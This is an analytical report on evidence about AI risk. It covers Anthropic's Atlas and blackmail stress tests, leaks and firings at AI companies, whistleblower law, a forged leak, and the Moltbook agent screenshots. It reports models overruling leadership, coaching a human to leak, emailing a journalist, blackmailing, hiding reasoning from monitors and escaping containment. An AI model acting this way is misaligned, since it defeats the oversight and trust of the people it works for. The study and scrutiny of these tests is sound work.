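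The script then increases the pressure by having Claude 5 launch, the employee in charge of the tests resign, and the older file disappear. Atlas tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. Atlas then gives the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, and tells her how a person could pass it on. She asks for help with the wording, and they write a post that looks like a routine question about methods. Jenny publishes it in a channel that other AI companies read. The full exchange is less one-sided than this outline suggests, because Jenny approached Atlas several times and Atlas warned her that she could lose her job.

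Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models and published all 260 transcripts. An AI judge counted only the runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in three runs and six other models in one each, for a total of nine. Opus 4.5, the model in the story, had none, partly because the researchers had revised the script. It had leaked more in earlier versions, which had a more active human go-between. Zero leaks in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

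The study gives no rate for the coaching of Jenny because the team had no reliable way to detect it automatically. The study describes similar or more blatant conduct in a few runs by other models. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a journalist and told Jenny to delete their conversation.

### What the Bureau found in the transcripts

A week after publication, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) identified the "leadership" that Atlas had overruled as a simulated Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His name appeared only in the transcripts, not in the company's 14,000-word post.

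The discovery shows the public that Anthropic's model bypassed the person with the most authority over it, at least in a fictional scenario. The post's description was accurate, but the word "leadership" left this unclear. The Bureau was able to report it without an insider or help from Anthropic, which had not replied to its request for comment by publication.

With transcripts, a reporter can also check whether a summary describes an exchange accurately. Lynch and colleagues write that leadership explicitly told Atlas to stand down. The Bureau opens by saying that Amodei told it to stop, but later says that his reply did so "in effect". In the lines that the two accounts quote, he says that he has seen the evidence, is confident in the result and has decided to proceed. Whether the Bureau's headline is right to say "disobeyed" depends a good deal on whether he also ordered Atlas to keep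 quiet, which any reader can check in the transcript.

The Bureau told readers that researchers had constructed the scenario and that no real employee had leaked anything. It did not say how often the behaviour occurred, that Opus 4.5 sent nothing outside in 20 later runs, or that nobody had measured the coaching.

Even these transcripts are incomplete, because the public viewer shows a summary of the model's reasoning rather than its raw chain of thought. The Bureau printed an image of this summary with a caption calling it Atlas's "internal reasoning process", which makes it sound more direct than it is.

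### Whether the scenario produced the result

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a year before the Atlas study. They compared the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

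Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want. They object to anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that attributes intentions to a model. They single out the blackmail scenario because it closed off other ways to meet the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They think it shows that models can behave this way but reveals little about how often they would in a less contrived setting. They also credit the field with high standards for releasing data and code.

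The complaint about anecdotes applies more to the coaching of Jenny than to the blackmail study, which ran each scenario 100 times. The server-room version also had a control in which the model had no reason to let the executive die. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled the emergency call in more than 1% of these control runs, so random errors cannot explain the high cancellation rates.

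The critics also wanted a comparison that keeps the conflict but makes the story harmless. They suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would consider the model dangerous if it wavered. The comparison would show how much of the behaviour comes from contradictory instructions in general. The blackmail would still matter, though, because safety training is supposed to make a model treat blackmail differently from a choice of dessert.

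Other critics experimented with the scenario themselves. In one rewritten version, they removed the instruction to analyse the situation, and ten runs of Opus 4 showed no self-preservation reasoning. When they removed the same instruction from the original scenario, the blackmail continued. So the instruction mattered in some settings but does not explain the published result.

A researcher who had worked on the blackmail study replied that the team had never hidden the artificial set-up. The work was a deliberate search for failures, and one failure is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher agreed that anyone estimating how likely a model is to misbehave needs good controls. The two sides were largely answering different questions, so this settles most of the dispute. They still disagree about how to describe a model's behaviour. Summerfield and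 colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose playing a villain on stage is little evidence of what the actor is like. The researcher answered that customers deal with the character, so it makes sense to describe what the character wants.

*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* defends artificial tests differently, arguing that real deployments are often just as strange because of common prompting habits and faults in the software around the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved, and nobody had designed that situation to provoke them.

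### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. In one version of the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 had instructions to consider whether its situation was real. In about 65% of runs it wrote that it was in a test, and in about 21% that it was in real use. Willison quotes the finding that it blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real. This suggests that the test understated the danger, though the only evidence is what the model wrote.

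Anthropic later got stronger evidence by intervening inside a model. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. For their main 2026 examples, they chose transcripts in which the model never mentions a test, but they acknowledge that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

An obviously staged scene could also make behaviour worse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude 4 models treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving like AIs in fiction. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Both of Lynch's studies used other names, Alex in 2025 and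 Atlas in 2026, which may have raised the rates of misbehaviour for Anthropic's models.

### Alarm and reassurance from the same company

Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. He added that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to call language models very dangerous while presenting itself as the company best placed to deal with them. Quanta called the scare stories "marketing copy".

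Shenk's suspicion is reasonable, especially about what researchers choose to study and publish. Lynch and colleagues say they searched for interesting failures and adjusted their scenarios using particular models, so a low rate of misbehavior in another model may mean only that they had not found a scenario that triggers it. Quanta's conclusion is too strong. The transcripts show that people prompted the models heavily, but the lie about the vision impairment and the blackmail still happened. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist Quanta interviewed, warned that a system with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was playing a role.

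The evidence of improvement also comes from Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the first of those scores deserve less weight because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios that closely resembled the test. In the team's experiments, this kind of training lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving behaviour on other tests. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

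Anthropic trained those later models on broader material, such as conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, rather than on the lookalike scenarios. Their scores of zero are therefore better evidence of a real improvement. But the test has been public since June 2025, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Publishing a scenario lets outsiders check the result, though it also makes the scenario less useful for testing future models.

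### What a rate of 96% means

How often a model blackmails people in ordinary use depends on how often it meets a situation that invites blackmail and how often it then resorts to it. The 2025 study measured how often models resorted to blackmail in one situation, but did not try to measure how often such situations arise. If one deployment in a million put Claude Opus 4 in that situation, the 96% rate would produce about one blackmail attempt per million deployments. Nobody knows how often the situation really occurs, or how the model would act in the many milder conflicts that the researchers did not stage.

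CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers, calls such experiments "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". A company deciding in 2025 whether to let Opus 4 read its email could learn from the study that safety training would not reliably prevent blackmail, but could not use the 96% blackmail rate to predict how many threats the model would make.

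## Insiders and leaked papers at AI companies

Anthropic chose to publish its blackmail and Atlas studies. Other evidence gets out because employees talk to reporters, or because a company exposes its own files by mistake. Four news stories published between April 2025 and November 2026 show how much the evidence behind such reports can vary. Reuters had internal rules from Meta, and Fortune had a draft announcement from Anthropic. The Financial Times and Axios relied on unnamed sources.

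### A rulebook and a draft announcement

In August 2025, Reuters (2025) described Meta's internal standards for its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The standards allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, give false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders with concerns, keeps a database of such disclosures. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists the source as an anonymous Meta employee and the document as 200 pages long and approved by Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist.

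Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed parts of it after Reuters asked questions. This is very strong authentication, because Meta had every reason to disown the document. The document is evidence of what Meta permitted, but showing what the chatbots did, or how often, would require chat records. The lack of chat records mattered less than usual in this case because the rule was scandalous even if no chatbot ever acted on it.

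Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) and Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* both opened with almost the same sentence as Reuters. Someone who saw the story in all three places saw only one news agency's reading of one document. Global News did put quotation marks around the worst phrases, which helps readers tell Meta's words from the reporter's.

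The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve all relevant records and hand documents to Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). The demand to preserve records was sensible because Meta had already changed the document. AIWI also lists a letter from 44 state attorneys general to AI companies, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and an overhaul of Meta's chatbot policies for teenagers.

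No one leaked the Anthropic document that Fortune reported on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that the software behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. This left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them, including a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. Roy Paz of the firm LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found the material separately, and Fortune asked Pauwels to assess it.

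The location of the files was good evidence of where they came from, and Anthropic soon removed the remaining doubt. When Fortune called, it closed the store, blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. But the company confirmed less than the draft claimed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The draft described the model as far ahead of every other at hacking. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned only "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity and other skills, and the company called the files early drafts. Even a genuine draft announcement is advertising and may exaggerate.

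In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, much as the draft had proposed. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The draft's alarm was therefore partly justified, but readers in March could not have known which part.

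### Eight people, then two dozen

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, attributes the claim to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but by April 2025 sometimes had less than a week. According to AIWI, the insiders also complained that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

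Eight people told the Financial Times that the time for testing OpenAI's models had shrunk. That claim could be checked for any model with two dates, the day the testers received it and the day they had to finish. City AM reports that OpenAI defended its automated tools and its testing of "near final" models, but does not report any denial that the time had shrunk. If OpenAI did not deny it, the disagreement is over whether faster testing is worse. Automation can do in a day what once took weeks. But according to AIWI, testers told the Financial Times that they had found some dangerous abilities only two months into the old six-month period, and a faster run of standard tests would not necessarily find those.

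AIWI overstates the evidence when it says that METR corroborated the story. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had evaluated a new OpenAI model "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools. This independently supports the part of the complaint about an outside tester's time, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had. The problem was not limited to OpenAI, since outside testers later had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

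AIWI credits the story with prompting congressional scrutiny. OpenAI has since published its own account of outside testing, which describes giving testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, direct access to the chain of thought. These measures let testers see more, but they don't determine how much time testers have.

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

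To support this, Mills points to public events, including an unreleased Anthropic model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the break-in at Hugging Face. She cites no internal documents, test scores or transcripts. The proof is good evidence that the unreleased models are powerful, and the break-in shows that containment has failed before, but neither shows how often the newest models escape or deceive.

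Testimony from more than two dozen people is convincing evidence that the companies are arguing about this, but weaker evidence about the models. The sources may have heard about the same few experiments from the same colleagues, and some of those who described the debate worked outside the two companies. The one researcher Mills quotes at length was talking about what will happen if companies make models smarter than people. Some insiders thought the control problem was fixable, but the headline leaves this out and describes the models as "too powerful to ever release".

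Neither company's reply contradicts the sources. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Both replies are consistent with either serious internal alarm or ordinary caution. The celebrity news site TMZ covered the story the same day in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), which brought the claim to a large audience but added no new evidence.

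| Disclosure | What the reporters had | What the company confirmed | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules | The document | That it was genuine, and that Meta had removed parts | Records of chats with children |
| Claude Mythos draft | A file from Anthropic's own system | The model, and advances in hacking skill | Independent tests of the model |
| OpenAI's testing time | Eight people | Its use of automated tests and near-final models | The dates testers started and finished |
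| Unreleased models | More than two dozen people | New safety rules (OpenAI); a training delay (Anthropic) | Results of the containment tests |

### Resignations as testimony

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded by putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judging current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report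 Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

A reporter can check that a named person held the job, ask follow-up questions and look for a grudge. Resigning also means giving something up, which suggests that the person is sincere. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it. But sincere people can be wrong, and Coxon's warning is mainly a forecast, which no internal file could confirm. Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to know what OpenAI left out of its safety reports, but outsiders would learn more from an example of an omission than from the word "broken".

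Without such specifics, people tend to judge the warning by what they already think. Platformer's column *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that an earlier open letter from OpenAI insiders, in 2024, would be a Rorschach test for its readers.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they handled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying they feared that staff would no longer feel free to raise safety concerns.

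ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

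Wang's account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune opinion piece by Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (Koch, 2026). She says that an IT error by OpenAI left her with access to an executive's email, and that she opened it by accident and reported this within minutes. The piece is partisan, since Koch founded AIWI and all three writers support whistleblowers.

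Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported for NPR a clash over whether the employees were punished for speaking out or had mishandled information. The two sides' accounts are closer than that suggests. Korbak agrees that he talked to METR, and Balesni's letter says he shared edited material. In their cases, the dispute is mostly about what their managers had authorised and whether they went beyond it. OpenAI holds the emails and policies that would answer this. METR presumably has copies of whatever Korbak sent it, but it relies on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because an email system normally records when someone opens a message and when they report it.

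OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence either way. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private on legal advice, and a company with a poor case would be equally vague.

Three weeks before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested. One of its footnotes cites a public post by Korbak. The citation shows that an employee's public remarks can help officials ask better questions, but it does not show why he lost his job. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also wanted the company to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

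When a safety incident leaves no trace outside an AI company, the public depends on the company or on an employee willing to take a risk to learn about it. Outsiders can uncover other incidents. Koch and his co-authors mention an attack by OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki that became public because outside investigators found it. Nolan (2026) therefore goes a little too far in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* in concluding that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

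### How often insiders go to the press

AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026 and classified 16 as being about AI safety. All 16 reached the public through journalists. Seven were about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic.

AIWI built the database from public sources such as news reports and congressional records, so it would miss a warning made privately to a regulator. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate the entries. Some entries fit the label loosely, such as one about slow progress on OpenAI's data centres and one in which the heads of non-profit groups complained, under their own names, about OpenAI's subpoenas. The tally supports the modest claim that a reporter has usually been involved when an anonymous insider's concern becomes public.

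AIWI's summaries mention internal documents, memos or screenshots in only five of the 16 cases. In the others, as with the Financial Times story, readers mostly had to rely on the reporter's judgement of anonymous sources.

In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes that almost all of them raised the matter informally and then tried an official channel before going to a reporter. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. One weakness, according to Transformer, is that reports go to the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

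### Why sources hold back the details

The details that let outsiders check a leak can also expose the leaker. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and a news story quotes a memo that 400 of them could open and describes a meeting that 200 attended. If access to the memo had nothing to do with attendance, about 20 people fit both details. A third detail that only a tenth of the staff could have known leaves about two. In a real company, the same teams tend to see the same things, so the list shrinks more slowly.

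Software speeds up the search for a leaker. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to AIWI's summary, staff gave the tool a news article, and it searched the company's internal messages, emails and documents for matching text and identified who had had access to the leaked information. The report came from one unnamed person, so it is no better documented than the other anonymous stories, but such a tool would not be technically hard to build.

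A reporter can protect a source by paraphrasing a document, withholding its date or describing it only in general terms, but each of these makes the story harder to check. Showing the original to an outside expert in private helps, although readers then have to trust the expert. Reuters succeeded in getting Meta to confirm a few passages, but the request also alerted the company, which changed the document before the story came out. A reporter who plans to ask for confirmation should first make sure a complete copy is somewhere safe.

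Nobody had leaked the Mythos draft, so Nolan at Fortune had no source to protect and could explain exactly where it came from and what the file looked like. Axios had more than two dozen people to protect, and they may have agreed to talk only if the story stayed vague. But a fake insider can be vague too, which is one reason editors try to learn who a source is even when they will never print the name.

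### Whom the law lets an employee tell

The legal protections differ in how sure an employee must be and whom the employee may tell. None requires proof, so an employee who had good grounds for a concern can still be protected if it turns out to be wrong.

| Law | What the employee must believe | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
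| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Suspicion that someone has broken the law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers | The employer or a public authority; the public only under certain conditions |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Transformer quotes a policy analyst who calls its protections the first for AI whistleblowers in any American state. The protections are narrow, covering only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A "catastrophic" risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Meta employee who exposed the chatbot rules would probably not have qualified. A tester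 who found that a large developer had skipped the safety checks it publicly promised would have a better claim, because the act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But the act would protect the tester only for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or investigator inside the company, not for going to the press.

California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only for concerns about a suspected breach of the law. The federal immunity for trade secrets has the same limit, and it protects people only from liability for revealing the secret, not from dismissal. Iskander Haykel, the analyst quoted by Transformer, warns that rules built around law-breaking may not cover someone worried about a catastrophic danger that no law yet forbids. Much of what the sources told Axios would be a concern of this kind.

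The EU's rules are the most favourable to people who go to the press. Employees may go public if they report to an authority and get no proper response within the deadline, usually three months. They may also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, that an authority would fail to act, or that they would suffer retaliation for reporting to it. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that act, and Transformer reports that the EU opened a secure channel for such reports in late 2025.

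U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if their employer has not broken the law, which would close much of Haykel's gap. Transformer wrote at the end of that year that any new federal protection for whistleblowers was unlikely to pass soon.

### What companies have to report

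Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for combining whistleblower protection with outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm, under the motto "trust but verify". State laws now do some of this, and they require companies to create records of information that used to come out only if someone was willing to talk.

Under SB 53 a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the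 Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028.

Reporters will not see most of this material. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. SB 53's definitions of an incident are also open to argument. Losing control of an AI model counts if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and neither happened at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this covers agents that falsified entries in their own transcripts during a hacking test.

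Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by Transformer, compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see containment tests like those the Axios sources described. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

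## A forged whistleblower and faked posts by AI agents

Reporters who promise a source anonymity sometimes end up protecting an impostor. In January 2026 a Reddit user posing as an engineer at a food-delivery company sent several reporters fake evidence of a secret algorithm. A forged leak from an AI company would probably look much like this hoax, even though the hoax had nothing to do with dangerous models. At the end of that month, people began sharing screenshots from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which the agents seemed to want to talk without humans listening.

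### The food-delivery hoax

The user, Trowaway_whistleblow, wrote on 2 January that his employer slowed down ordinary orders to make priority delivery look faster. He also claimed that drivers who accepted every badly paid order got a high "desperation score" and stopped seeing the well-paid ones. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* reports that the post got more than 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and 36 million views on X.

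Some journalists took the post seriously. The Verge, a technology news site, linked to it and asked readers which company they thought it was about. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* points out that the question was still up without a correction after The Verge had reported the hoax. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) also found that some news outlets had given the allegations credibility.

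Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, nearly believed the accusations too. He explains in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* that they fitted what delivery companies had done before. Uber, for example, had once used a secret tool called Greyball to hide from regulators. Newton messaged the user, who replied within minutes and soon sent a photo of an Uber Eats staff badge with the name hidden. The next morning the user sent an 18-page paper, marked confidential and full of charts and formulas, on the system behind the desperation score. It looked like many AI papers Newton had read, and he admits it fooled him at first.

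Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help him understand the paper, and the source answered, "Not really." Newton was suspicious by then and uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools put in their images. Gemini found the watermark. Newton then asked for the man's name and a LinkedIn profile. The source replied "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his messaging account a few hours later.

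A former engineer at a ride-hailing company read the paper for Newton and found various mistakes. He said real companies run experiments and describe the results in narrow documents, and don't write down sinister plans for exploiting people. Other warning signs could be noticed without expertise. The paper was supposed to be about software, but it backed up all the other accusations in the Reddit post, including one about evading regulators. It also proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying and arguments. The Reddit post was in much better English than the source's messages.

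An honest but frightened source might also have refused to give a name or involve a colleague. The paper's contents are much harder to explain if the source was honest, because a company has no reason to put all of one whistleblower's complaints in a single technical document.

Uber and DoorDash both denied the story, but a guilty company would probably have denied it too. Meta's confirmation of its leaked chatbot rules was far better evidence because the admission damaged Meta.

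### What the detectors found

The Verge's *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) describes running the 586-word post through eight AI tools. Five classified it as likely AI-generated, two classified it as human-written, and ChatGPT's answer was in between. The majority result is weak evidence because three of the eight tools were general chatbots, which are unreliable at identifying who wrote a text.

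The better commercial detectors make few mistakes on ordinary prose, but a forger can beat them. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* reports a test of Pangram, one of the five tools that caught the Reddit post. Pangram often failed to recognise AI text that rhymed or repeated itself. In a set of 588 samples built to exploit this weakness, it labelled AI text as human 86% of the time.

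Even a perfect detector would not have shown reporters whether the accusations were true. An engineer with a true story might ask a chatbot to rewrite it so colleagues would not recognise his style, and people can make up stories without AI.

The watermark was stronger evidence than any of the text scores, but it was not conclusive. According to Gemini, Google AI had "edited or generated" most or all of the image. A real employee who used a Google tool to blur his name might have got the same result. Finding no watermark would have been even weaker evidence, since a forger can use an image generator that does not add one.

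The Verge also corrected its article because it had first cited Gemini's written comments on the badge as evidence. Those comments were a chatbot's opinion of an image, whereas the watermark check looks for a signal that Google put in the image.

### Why a long document now proves less

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found such a paper highly credible because it would have taken so long to put together. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the people who bring a reporter this kind of story are genuine, so the odds are 1 to 4. If a genuine source is 50 times as likely as a hoaxer to produce a long technical paper, the paper raises the odds to 50 to 4, a probability of about 93%. If a hoaxer can produce one just as easily, the probability stays at 20%.

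The reporter then needs a test that is still hard to fake, such as asking the source to prove where he works. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of genuine sources would pass this test and only 2% of hoaxers would. A pass raises the probability that the source is genuine from 20% to about 88%. A refusal or failure lowers it to about 9%, which is a good reason not to publish but does not prove a hoax.

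Easy forgery can also lower the odds, before any checks, that a source is genuine. If hoaxes become ten times as common and real leaks do not, those odds fall from 1:4 to 1:40, and even a source who passes the identity test has only a 43% chance of being genuine. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes the newsletter Indicator, told Newton that fabricators can now swamp reporters with evidence good enough to need checking, which takes time away from real leads.

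### The Moltbook screenshots

Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's computer and prompts the model at regular intervals. The owner can write the files that set the agent's personality and interests.

Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing encrypted channels and a language that humans could not read. Reason (2026) quotes a New York Post headline that read, "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall." Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the agents' behaviour the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the screenshots he quoted turned out to be fake.

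Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for the originals of the three most viral screenshots about private communication. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI* quotes his findings that two of the posts came from agents linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third did not exist. Reason's wording, that the third post may never have existed, is more careful because someone could have deleted it.

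Stewart's institute campaigns about the dangers of AI, so he had little reason to dismiss the posts. In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), he says that AI scheming is a real concern but that Moltbook is not "a very clean experiment" for observing it.

A post's link to a marketer does not show that a person typed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* reports that Eudaemon_0, an agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, preferred an app its own user had created. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought this showed excessive loyalty more than rebellion, perhaps with some direct puppeteering by the user. A screenshot of such a post could be accurate and still mislead, because it would not show that the agent's user had created the app.

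### Who could post as an agent

People could post on Moltbook without hacking it. *Humans can post on Moltbook* explains that agents submitted their posts through a simple web request, which anyone could also send by hand.

A much worse flaw gave strangers control of other people's agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database key that the security company found in code the site sent to every visitor's browser. The key was not secret, but Moltbook had not set the rules that should have limited the access it gave. Anyone who used it could read every agent's login credentials and post as any of them. Wiz's researchers also changed the text of a live post to prove that they could. Moltbook blocked such edits on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Before then, a post's presence on the site did not prove that the named agent had written it or that the wording was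 original.

Moltbook's check on who owned an agent could also fail. The hacker Jamieson O'Reilly told Field that he had tricked Grok, the chatbot on X, into posting Moltbook's verification code. This gave him a verified Moltbook account in Grok's name.

Moltbook's claim to have 1.5 million agents was equally unreliable. Wiz found only about 17,000 owners in the database, or 88 agents per owner. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included those, the other owners had about 30 agents each on average.

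### Attempts to separate people from machines

The most ambitious attempt, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), used the timing of posts. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, because OpenClaw wakes it on a schedule, and that a person interrupting it would make the intervals less regular. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

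Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Li also traced six viral themes, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, to the first author to post about each. None of those authors was clearly autonomous. Li left the origin of the "secret language" posts unresolved because the evidence was mixed.

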